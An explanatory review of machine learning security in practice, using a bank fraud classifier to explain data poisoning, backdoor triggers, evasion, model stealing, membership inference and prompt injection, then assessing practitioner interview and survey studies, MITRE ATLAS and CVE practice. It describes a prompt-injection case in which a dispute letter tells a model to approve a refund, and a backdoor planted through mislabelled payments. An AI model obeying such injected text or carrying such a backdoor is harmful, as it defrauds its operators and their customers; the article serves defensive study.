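# How machine learning practitioners handle security risks and communicate them within teams

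## The attacks, the people involved and how researchers study them

In machine learning (ML), a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. ML practitioners are the people whose job is to collect the examples, build the models, and deploy and maintain them. Their everyday choices about which data to accept, who may query a model and what to monitor largely determine how well a system resists attempts to fool it, copy it or find out whose data went into it. Since about 2020, researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners to learn what they know about such attacks and what they do about them.

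Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the research field that studies attacks through a model's training data, inputs or outputs, and the defences against them. In banks, AML often means anti-money laundering, so the abbreviation can cause confusion. Conventional security covers everything that is not specific to ML, such as access control, encryption, patching and network defence.

### One fraud classifier, from data to deployment

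Suppose a bank trains a classifier to tell fraudulent card payments from genuine ones. The bank collects past payments labelled "fraud" or "genuine", trains a model on them, tests it on payments it has not seen, and then lets it accept or block live payments. These steps make up the ML pipeline. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that customers' habits change and the system has to keep adapting. The bank therefore repeats the steps, retraining the model on recent payments every week or two.

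An attack can enter this loop at one step and do its damage at another. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, drew this as a set of arrows, each running from the step the attacker controls to the step that suffers. For the bank, with two additions for systems that use language models or downloaded models, the map looks like this:

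| Attack | Where it enters | Where the effect appears | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection and labelling | Live decisions, sometimes already the test results | A way to add or change training records |
| Backdoor | Data collection, or training that someone else carries out | Live payments that carry the trigger | Influence on training, then control of a later payment |
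| Evasion | A live payment | The decision on that payment | The ability to submit payments |
| Model stealing | Live queries | Outside the bank, in the attacker's copy | Many queries and their answers |
| Membership inference | Live queries | Outside the bank, in what the attacker learns about a person | Queries, preferably with confidence scores |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | The model's answer or action | A way to put text in front of the model |
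| Malicious model file | The download of a supplier's model | The machine that loads it, or later predictions | A bank that trusts the supplier |

Data poisoning means changing the training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest method is label flipping. In fraud detection, this means labelling frauds as genuine in the training set, or the reverse. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut recall, the share of real frauds the model catches, from 88% to 47%. The flips were random and required no inside knowledge of the model.

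Researchers disagree about whether an outsider could do this to a bank. Lunghi and colleagues think it would be very hard, because the training set is not available online and a production system handles so many payments that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to matter. They conclude that evasion is the attack to worry about. But Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, ran poisoning attacks on fraud detectors built from two real bank datasets and found that the attacks worked even when the attacker knew very little about the target. Periodic retraining helps explain how. In a master's thesis on attacks against banking fraud detection, Biarese points out that a fraud the current model misses also enters the training data for the next one. An attacker who evades detection can therefore poison the model without directly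 accessing the bank's database.

The two positions are probably less opposed than they look. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates poisoning that degrades a whole model from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers on a few chosen cases. The objection from sheer volume applies most strongly to the first kind, which is also easier to notice because it lowers the accuracy figures that teams already watch.

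A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose someone adds training records in which payments of a specific, unusual amount to one type of shop are always labelled "genuine". The model learns the association, and the attacker later uses a stolen card to pay that amount at that type of shop. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because the model handles payments without the trigger normally. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, use backdoors to show that an attack's effect can appear long after its cause. The backdoor enters during data collection, and the team has to stop it then or during model development, but the wrong classification shows up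 only in production.

Evasion attacks alter a model's input, not the model itself, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. With images, a change too small for a person to notice can be enough. Payments are harder to alter, as Lunghi and colleagues note, because an amount cannot be negative and many of the features combine an account's past transactions, which the fraudster did not make. But a fraudster can obtain a batch of stolen cards, try various payments and watch which ones the bank blocks. Researchers call this a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the system's answers. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model in full, and grey-box attacks lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure should not be applied to banking. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper proposing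 a new attack on card fraud detection, calls query-based attacks exceptionally hard to apply there. A thousand payment attempts are much harder to make than a thousand queries to an online image service, because the bank may block the cards.

If the bank also sells its fraud scores to online shops, which send in the details of a payment and get back a number, one of those shops could store the answers to many queries and train a substitute model on them. This is called model stealing. The attacker cannot make an exact copy, according to the results that Vassilev and colleagues review, but a substitute that performs about as well may be just as useful. The attacker can also use the substitute to prepare other attacks, by studying it in full, crafting adversarial examples against it and trying them on the original.

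The same shop could attempt membership inference, working out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. The simplest method works because training lowers the model's error, or loss, on the records it trains on. For a typical classifier, the loss on one record is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for one payment and 0.60 for another, the losses are about 0.01 and 0.51. An attacker who estimates the average training loss at 0.10 would guess that the first payment was in the training set and the second was not. A correct guess about a fraud model reveals little more than that someone was a customer, but a correct guess about a model trained on patients with a rare disease reveals a diagnosis.

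Language models allow a new kind of attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's intent. If the bank uses a language model to read customers' dispute letters and recommend refunds, a customer can include a sentence instructing the model to approve the claim. The NIST taxonomy lists prompt injection under all four of its headings for harm to generative systems: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, and misuse.

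Many teams also start from a model that somebody else trained, and the file can be malicious in two ways. It may contain ordinary malware that runs on the machine that loads it, which conventional scanning has a chance of finding. Or the code may be clean while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, contain a backdoor. Further training on the bank's own clean data does not always remove a backdoor, since researchers have built some that survive retraining of a model's last few layers.

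### Why conventional security leaves a gap

The shop that copies the fraud model has a contract and a valid password. Access control, encryption and the bank's fully patched servers don't prevent the copying, because the shop is authorized to use the system. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, the ability to send queries and read the answers is enough for black-box evasion, membership inference and model stealing.

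There is also no faulty line of code to patch, because the weakness lies in what the model learned from its data. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the ML algorithms in wide use, so defenders mostly adopt what appears to work, and it often stops working. One research team got around all 13 published defences against evasion that it tested. The defences that have held up better have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. These defences are also specific to the attack. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one record, restricts membership inference but guarantees nothing against model stealing.

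Conventional security still helps protect machine learning systems. Against targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls on the training data and records of where the data came from, among other measures. Problems arise when a team assumes that such measures cover everything. One data scientist and manager in banking told Mink and colleagues that the security team would be the "first line of defense" against an attack on the models. But the organisation's clients could send inputs to its models and read the outputs, so an untrustworthy client could have extracted data without going through the security team.

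### Who sees what

In the bank, a data engineer collects payments and labels and prepares them for use. A data scientist uses them to train a model and judges it by its test results. An ML engineer puts the model into service and monitors it. Security staff look after accounts, networks and servers. A manager sets deadlines, budgets and targets. A client, such as the shop that buys fraud scores, sees the model's answers and complains when they are wrong. Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles.

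Each of them sees a different part of a backdoor. The data engineer handles the odd records but has no sign that they matter, since that depends on what the model learns from them. The data scientist gets a model with good test results, the ML engineer sees normal traffic, and the security staff see no break-in. Nobody has a reason to look until money goes missing, and the first to notice may be the client, who knows nothing about how the bank collects its data. Interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that some workplaces are like this. Data scientists described having no part in gathering data or not knowing how others had secured it, and a data engineer knew little about the models that colleagues meant to build.

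Clients and managers also often write the project's requirements, and if they have never heard of these attacks, the requirements will not mention them.

### How researchers study practitioners

Most of what is known comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher uses a guide with the same topics for everyone but can follow up on their answers. Some studies add a drawing task. Bieringer and colleagues, for example, asked 15 practitioners to sketch their own pipelines and mark where an attack might occur. A drawing can show things that people don't say, such as whether they think of the model as one box or as part of a larger system.

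The researchers then code the transcripts by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages, such as "model stealing" or "not my responsibility". In open coding, they invent the labels as they read. They then group the labels into categories (axial coding) and relate the categories to the research questions (selective coding). Two people can read the same passage differently, so many studies have two coders work independently and report how closely they agreed.

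Raw agreement flatters the coders, because some of it would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each coder applied the label at random, at their usual rate. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 passages mentions poisoning. Both say yes to 20, both say no to 60, and each says yes to another 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 passages, so p_o = 0.80. Each says yes 30% of the time, so p_e = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. This gives κ = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is rather modest.

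Bieringer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for their interviews, above their threshold of 0.61 for good agreement. The coders agreed on 989 codes and disagreed on 136, which is 88% raw agreement. A high kappa shows that two people applied a set of labels consistently, but not that the labels were right or that the interviewees were telling the truth. Mink and colleagues deliberately left out the statistic because they wanted to discover which obstacles exist, not count them, and they worried that aiming for agreement would oversimplify what people had told them.

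Online surveys reach more people and use the same wording for everyone, but researchers can't ask respondents what they meant. One practitioner in the drawing study took the word "backdoor" in the questionnaire to mean tampered Python modules. The interviewers could hear the confusion, whereas an online survey would have recorded only that the practitioner ticked "backdoor".

Both methods depend on self-report. People forget, and they describe their work as a little more careful than it is, especially to a stranger interested in security. Questions can also create the concern they are meant to measure, so Bieringer and colleagues asked about familiarity with specific attacks only after the interview. Recruitment can also bias the sample, because people who care about security are more likely to agree to talk about it. Mink and colleagues therefore left security and privacy out of their advertisement.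 They advertised on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and acknowledge that practitioners there may differ from others.

### What fifteen interviews can show

Interviewers usually stop at saturation, when further interviews raise nothing new. Bieringer and colleagues heard no new topics after the eighth interview and stopped at fifteen. The chance that such a study misses a view depends on how common the view is. If a share p of all practitioners holds it, and the interviewees are a random draw, then n interviews miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a view held by 20%, fifteen interviews miss it with probability 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. For one held by 10%, the probability is 0.9^15, or about 21%, and it takes 29 interviews to bring it below 5%. A small study is quite good at finding common views but can easily miss a rarer one that matters.

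Small interview studies are poor at measuring how common a view is. If 7 of 15 randomly chosen practitioners doubted that anyone would attack their system, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method). The samples are also not random. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinational companies, but both refused after internal risk assessments, so every participant came from a European organisation with fewer than 200 employees. Counts from such a study describe only its participants, and interviewing more start-ups would not show what happens in the companies that declined.

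## Interviews at 28 organisations: which attacks they feared and what they lacked

Microsoft had less trouble getting interviews at large companies. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building the models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

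The largest groups were cybersecurity companies (10), healthcare organisations (5) and government bodies (4). There were also two consultancies, two banks and one organisation each from social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. None were start-ups, and most operated in the United States or Europe. Sixteen built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, ten rented machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, and two wrote their systems from scratch. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps for each stage of software development, though the larger ones followed it more formally.

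### The attack each organisation feared most

The interviewers went through eleven attacks from a taxonomy that Kumar had co-written and asked respondents to pick the single attack that would affect their organisation most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
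| Attack on the ML supply chain | 0 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |
| Reprogramming the model | 0 |
| Malicious ML provider recovering training data | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

Model inversion means reconstructing training data, or typical features of it, from a model's answers. Reprogramming means getting a model to do a task its owner never intended.

The choices add up to 29, although the 28 organisations had one choice each. The paper's list of sectors also adds up to 29, so the authors may have counted one organisation twice, but they don't explain it. Poisoning would still be the top choice if one were removed. Chance is a bigger problem. Ten respondents chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, but if organisations in general feared the two attacks equally, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Poisoning was clearly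 a common worry in this group, but the table can't show that it outranks model stealing across industry.

The zeros are also easy to misread, because each respondent chose only one attack and may have feared others. Respondents were interested in adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a doctored road sign, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that nobody picked them because the organisations had no cars or drones. Nobody picked "attacking the ML supply chain" either, but the paper illustrates it with the same research paper as "backdoored ML", which four picked. An organisation worried about a supplier's backdoored model could reasonably have picked either, so the zero is weak evidence that nobody worried about suppliers.

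The paper suggests that concern about poisoning may stem from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. A medium-sized financial technology firm, which uses models to recommend products, mentioned Tay when it described its worries.

Kumar and colleagues also write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, but their table doesn't support this. The two attacks in it that most directly expose training data, model inversion and membership inference, were chosen seven times in total, compared with ten for poisoning. Privacy was still a real concern, though. One bank wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so.

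### What the organisations lacked

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only 5 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the top threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

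The study's best-known figure, from its introduction, is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The findings give 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure probably counts those three as lacking tools. The percentages are almost the same (89% and 88%), but 22 of 25 is safer to quote because those three did not admit to lacking tools. It is also somewhat unclear what the number measures. The accompanying table records answers to "Do you secure your ML systems today", with 3 yes and 22 no, and an organisation could own suitable tools without using them.

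Two assumptions help explain why so few had done anything. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in the toolkits TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras to be secure already and to have withstood adversarial attacks. Kumar and colleagues think this expectation came from ordinary software, where people assume that a library from Google or Facebook has been heavily tested for security. But even if the library is flawless, a model trained on payment records whose labels someone has flipped will learn from the false labels.

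The other assumption was that the cloud provider handles security. One respondent who rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". A provider can protect its own servers and limit how fast anyone sends queries, but it cannot tell which of a customer's training records are false, or which of that customer's clients is collecting answers to copy the model.

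One ML engineer did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know its likely failure modes: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

### How far to trust a Microsoft study

All eight authors worked for Microsoft, which sells cloud machine learning, created the SDL and had an interest in the conclusion that the SDL needs extending. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* used the figure of 25 out of 28 to launch a new security framework. Kumar co-wrote that announcement, according to PortSwigger's *Framework aimed at helping security pros detect and remediate threats*. An organisation that talks to a large supplier also has a reason to say it wants more tools and guidance.

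Readers cannot check much of this, because the paper does not describe how Microsoft recruited the organisations or analysed the transcripts. It also lacks figures for agreement between coders like those Bieringer and colleagues published.

The choice of organisations probably biases the results in the other direction. By the paper's count, 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields (its sector list gives 23), and all had relatively mature ML programmes, so they should have been better prepared than most. If most of them still had no defences in 2020, a food company with its first model was unlikely to be doing better. The skewed sample therefore makes the main finding more believable, but it makes the ranking of fears less so, because the group included hospitals and government bodies, which hold sensitive records, and no vehicle makers.

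The study inspired a new round of interviews with industry professionals, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

### Twelve gaps in the development process

Most of the paper covers what ordinary software developers have and ML developers lacked, using the SDL as the standard for comparison. The SDL grew out of Microsoft's response to Code Red, a computer worm that exploited a one-line error in the company's web server in July 2001. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped new development for two months so that security experts and developers could fix known bugs together. Kumar and colleagues credit the resulting process with a 45% drop in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and a 91% drop from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These figures compare different products before and after the SDL, so other changes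 may account for part of the drop.

The authors went through the process step by step and listed twelve gaps.

| Stage | Gap | What ordinary software had | The position for ML in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Attack repository | ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue of attackers' techniques | Plenty of research, no shared catalogue |
| Development | Secure coding practice | Rules for Python, Java, C and C++ | Sparse guidance, with TensorFlow ahead of the others |
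| Development | Static and dynamic analysis | Tools that check code before or while it runs | Some attack-testing tools, few for stealing or inference attacks |
| Development | Auditing and logging | Records of security events | Early sketches of what to record |
| Development | Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a format that analysts share | Analysts had no view into ML environments |
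| Deployment | Automated tools | Security checks at every build | Attack tests not yet part of the build |
| Deployment | Red teaming | Independent teams that attack the system | Facebook had started a team, others had barely explored it |
| Deployment | Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders inspect source code | No settled way to inspect platforms and models |
| Under attack | Tracking and scoring vulnerabilities | A public number and a severity score for each flaw | No agreed way to score, no scanner for known flaws |
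| Under attack | Incident response | Steps for finding and isolating affected machines | Models too entangled with other systems to isolate easily |
| Under attack | Forensics | Established ways to collect evidence | Unclear which evidence to keep |
| Under attack | Remediation | Regular patches | No guidelines for repairing a model |

The paper argues that the SDL leaves room for imperfect solutions, provided that developers know where an imperfection matters. For example, an outdated random-number function is unacceptable for generating cryptographic secrets but good enough for numbering processes on a computer. The paper calls for similar advice for machine learning, sorted by how serious the consequences would be, and does not expect complete solutions. This is a sensible aim for a field without proven defences.

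Progress since 2020 has been uneven, and Microsoft's own process is an example. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that it was expanding the SDL for AI to cover threat modelling, observability (being able to see what a system is doing), protection of an AI system's memory, identity and access rules for agents, the publishing of models, and shutdown mechanisms. Observability addresses the complaint about logging and monitoring, and shutdown mechanisms relate to containing an attack. But Microsoft only named these areas and said practical guidance would follow "in the coming months", six years after its own researchers had listed the gaps.

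### The attack repository: MITRE ATLAS

Of these gaps, the lack of an attack repository is the one that others have done most to fill. Kumar and colleagues had proposed extending ATT&CK, which security analysts already used widely. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, the US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others. It copied ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one, and included only attacks that its makers had judged effective against ML systems in real use. MITRE hoped that a common vocabulary would also help organisations work together.

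The matrix later became ATLAS, which lists tactics (the attacker's goal at each stage), techniques (how the attacker pursues it), mitigations and case studies. In autumn 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and each technique gained a label for the strength of its evidence. "Feasible", for example, means that someone has shown the technique to work in research. The labels address an old complaint from analysts, who could not tell laboratory demonstrations from what criminals do. By November ATLAS had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log.

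Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has added many techniques aimed at language models and agents. Sixteen companies contributed to this round of work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks.

It is much harder to tell from a list of contributors how many teams use ATLAS. The contributors are also large firms with security departments, much like the organisations in the 2020 study. A small hint comes from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, whose *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS for threat modelling but lists it under "Assess", the firm's category for things worth exploring, rather than "Adopt".

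ATLAS is also a separate catalogue, whereas Kumar and colleagues wanted analysts to see attacks on models and conventional attacks in a single view, preferably inside ATT&CK. The separation matters because attackers mix the two. In its 2020 announcement, Microsoft described attackers who used phishing, or moved from machine to machine inside a network, alongside adversarial ML techniques. ATT&CK has begun to change, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the additions of October 2026. "AI-enabled" covers attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from attacks on AI.

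### Red teams and incident response

Kumar and colleagues divided risk into the damage an attack would do and the likelihood of its happening. Developers can estimate the damage through threat modelling, but to estimate the likelihood they need a red team, an independent group that tries to break the system by any available means. NVIDIA has had a red team for AI for several years, and its *Security for AI* reports that the team has evaluated many different systems. Because NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, its example reveals little about hospitals or insurers. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that organisations without a red team can use to reproduce an attack, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot. As of May 2026, a public release of the code was planned but had not yet happened.

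Those scripts are for rehearsing attacks. An incident response playbook tells staff what to do after a real one, and it is harder to write for machine learning. When ransomware hits a computer, responders look for other machines connected to it and take them off the network. If the bank discovers poisoned records in its fraud classifier, switching the model off stops the damage but also the fraud checks, and other systems may depend on its scores. The responders would then have to decide whether to examine the model file, the training data, the stored queries or all of them, and a cloud provider may hold some of these.

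Repairing a model is no simpler. Microsoft could suspend Tay, but a company can't easily withdraw a model that already runs on customers' devices. Retraining may not help, since an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to confirm that a repaired model has lost the weakness and still performs as well as before.

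The closest thing to progress here is faster information sharing. MITRE has published its first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, the start of a process for quickly analysing new AI incidents and issuing defensive advice. Responders can use it to learn what happened elsewhere, but they still need a plan made in advance to decide what to do about the bank's own classifier.

### Identifiers and severity scores

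When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, it receives a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. For example, a 2020 flaw in Internet Explorer is listed as CVE-2020-0674, with a score of 7.5. People use the number to refer to the same flaw, and companies use it to check whether they are affected. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register ML vulnerabilities in the same way.

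Few of the entries so far concern attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1,340 (1.05%) as conventional flaws in the AI supply chain and about 670 (0.52%) as involving adversarial attacks. The second number is uncertain, because if the system had wrongly flagged one ordinary CVE in 200, that alone would have produced about 640 false hits.

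The low count partly reflects a dispute about whether a model can have a vulnerability at all. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) argues that in nearly all cases it can't. A model that an attacker fools or copies is still turning inputs into outputs as it was built to do, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker query it freely. Evasion and membership inference also threaten models in general, so a CVE number for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored through its training data, because that flaw belongs to a specific file that users can identify and remove.

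Another difficulty, according to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), is that a claim about a flaw in a model has to meet a statistical standard. Every fraud classifier misses some frauds, so a single miss doesn't prove that the model is flawed. Whoever reports the flaw has to show that the model fails unusually often under some condition.

NVIDIA's argument works well for evasion, where the answer to "are we affected?" is nearly always yes. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because an application's developer can limit what an injected instruction does but often can't stop the model from following it. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in who gets blamed.

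Practice is nevertheless moving towards NVIDIA's position. The CVE Board (2025), which helps to run the numbering system, discussed a draft guide to when flaws in AI products should receive a number, and the working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications, not models. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI also generally assigns no numbers to flaws on its own servers. Customers cannot patch those servers, but they would at least learn from a number that the flaw had existed. Prompt injection does have an entry in MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a companion list of kinds of flaw rather than individual ones.

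Scoring is less advanced than numbering. By 2020 Microsoft had published a "bug bar" for ranking attacks on ML systems, and its *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* refers incident responders to it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its scores are meant to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, restrict its features or retire it. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Because the system is for agents, it offers little help to a bank that needs to rank a poisoned fraud classifier against the other problems on its list.

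The public system that Kumar and colleagues wanted to join has trouble keeping up with ordinary software. NIST (2026), whose database adds severity scores and product details to CVEs, has been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024. In April 2026 it announced that it would add this information only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held that July, but the forum was about the large number of software flaws that AI tools now find.

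## Awareness surveys: what practitioners know about attacks and defences

Kumar and colleagues asked one or two people to speak for each organisation, so their study gives little evidence of what the average data scientist or engineer knows. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) used an online survey to ask practitioners about their own knowledge. The four researchers worked at the Freie Universität Berlin and two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation.

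### From free text to a questionnaire

Forty-one people at AI-related companies in eleven European countries and 32 students on a university ML course completed a pilot survey. It asked them to describe in their own words the threats to ML models they knew of and the measures against them, so people could report an attack without knowing its usual name. Two researchers sorted the answers independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93.

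The main questionnaire covered four attacks, 14 protective practices and eight software libraries drawn from the answers. Each attack and practice had a short explanation next to it, so that nobody would tick "unfamiliar" only because of the wording.

The four attacks were poisoning, evasion, inversion and impersonation. The questionnaire defined inversion broadly, as querying a model to learn about its training data. In impersonation, the attacker imitates a real person's data record to gain access or to prepare an attack on that person. The questionnaire left out model stealing, although Kumar's respondents chose it more often than any attack except poisoning. Two of the 14 practices are meant to deal with model stealing. Delaying a model's replies slows copying, and watermarking helps an owner recognise a stolen copy.

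The main survey ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and the researchers removed 11 students, leaving 83 practitioners. Among later papers, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* gives the number as 72 and calls the respondents interviewees, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, gives the correct 83.

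Most of the 83 respondents worked in Europe (64), and 49 had only one to three years of experience with ML. They could name several fields in which they used it, and more named academic research (48) than industry (38). The respondent quoted in the paper's title, who had never thought about security, went on to explain that the systems were "research oriented rather than production oriented", which makes the lack of attention to security much more understandable than the title suggests.

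Respondents were unpaid and learned the survey's subject at the start, so the survey probably attracted people who already cared about security. Practitioners in general may well know less than these 83.

### How the awareness score works

Respondents marked each of 18 items, the four attacks and the 14 practices, as "implemented", "familiar" or "not familiar". For an attack, "implemented" meant that the respondent had put a defence against it in place. Boenisch and colleagues combined the items using factor analysis, a method for finding a hidden quantity, or factor, that could explain why people who know one item tend to know the others. Each item gets a loading, which is roughly its correlation with the factor. A single factor explained 34% of the variation in the answers.

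The researchers kept the 13 items with loadings above 0.45 and dropped five: adversarial training, observing a model's inputs, smoothing its outputs, federated learning and system security. Dropping items with low loadings is normal statistical practice, but here it oddly means that knowing about access control adds to a person's score while knowing about adversarial training, a defence designed specifically against evasion, does not.

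The resulting factor scores f ran from −1.55 to 2.21, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1:

awareness = (f + 1.55) / 3.76

The least aware respondent therefore scored 0 and the most aware scored 1. The median score was 0.389, and the middle half of respondents scored between 0.173 and 0.522.

The median awareness score of 0.389 has no fixed threshold for low awareness, because scores were scaled to the highest one in the sample. If the best-informed respondent had not taken part and the next-highest score before scaling had been 1.5, the median would have risen to about 0.48 without anyone knowing more. The score can rank these 83 people against each other, but the paper's conclusion that awareness was "relatively low" has to rest on their individual answers.

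### What the respondents knew and used

Of the respondents, 24%, or about 20 people, knew none of the four attacks, even with an explanation provided. More than half had heard of each attack, and between 10% and 20% had implemented a defence against it. Boenisch and colleagues describe this last group as having "implemented an attack", but the question was about solutions to prevent one. They show the results for individual attacks only in a chart, and found no significant difference between the four in knowledge or defence.

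The 14 practices differed much more. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups:

| Practices | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Cleaning training data, recording where data came from, access control, system security, combining several models, observing inputs | Up to half had implemented them |
| Smoothing outputs, delaying replies, adversarial training, federated learning (training on many devices without pooling their data) | Few had implemented them, though more knew of them than of the privacy methods below |
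| Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data), watermarking, privacy-preserving record linkage (matching records across datasets without revealing sensitive details) | Most did not know them and very few had implemented them |

The practices in the first row are all conventional security or ordinary ML work. A team that cleans its data to improve accuracy could truthfully tick the first box without having thought about attackers, so even these numbers may overstate how much respondents consider security.

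Very few practitioners had used any of the eight libraries, which included CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. About half had heard of TensorFlow Privacy, far more than had heard of any other library, though some may only have recognised the name TensorFlow.

Lack of concern doesn't explain these results well. Of the 83 respondents, 54 (65%) called the security of their models important or very important, but these ratings barely correlated with awareness (0.07). Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave the answer they thought was expected in a security survey.

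### Who was responsible

Survey respondents also reported who handles the security of ML models at their workplace. Most named themselves, a group or a designated expert, but some, in small and large companies alike, answered "nobody". In the comments, several named the IT department, and others named whoever deploys the model.

The researchers found no significant link between company size and who was responsible, but their test had little chance of detecting one. It divided about 80 people among 45 combinations of size and answer, an average of fewer than two per combination, while the usual rule of thumb is at least five. In their discussion, they also suggest that the people responsible tend to be better educated, but their own test doesn't support this (adjusted p = 0.395).

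### Why awareness might rise with experience

Years of work with ML had the strongest link to awareness, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 83 respondents, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.54. People who built custom models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing libraries.

Academic education showed no effect, but 80 of the 83 respondents had a degree, and 55 of them held a master's as their highest. The survey could therefore compare degree levels, but it had almost nobody without a degree for comparison. Degree level also doesn't show what someone studied. Only 25 respondents had learned about ML security at university, compared with 61 through practice and 56 through self-study. The abstract also reports no correlation with field of work, but the researchers only compared averages by eye,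 because respondents could belong to several fields at once.

The link with experience probably arises because people learn on the job, even though few projects require anyone to study these attacks. An earlier study of Python developers by Acar and colleagues, which Boenisch and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. Each year of experience was associated with a roughly 5% higher likelihood of writing secure code, while being a student or a professional made no significant difference.

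Other explanations fit just as well. Experienced people may get different work, such as designing models from scratch, and may learn about attacks from that work rather than from their years in the field. The researchers tested experience and role separately, so their results can't distinguish the two effects. People who find security interesting may also stay in the field longer. Or the survey may have attracted different kinds of people at each career stage. For example, busy senior staff may have answered only if they already knew the subject.

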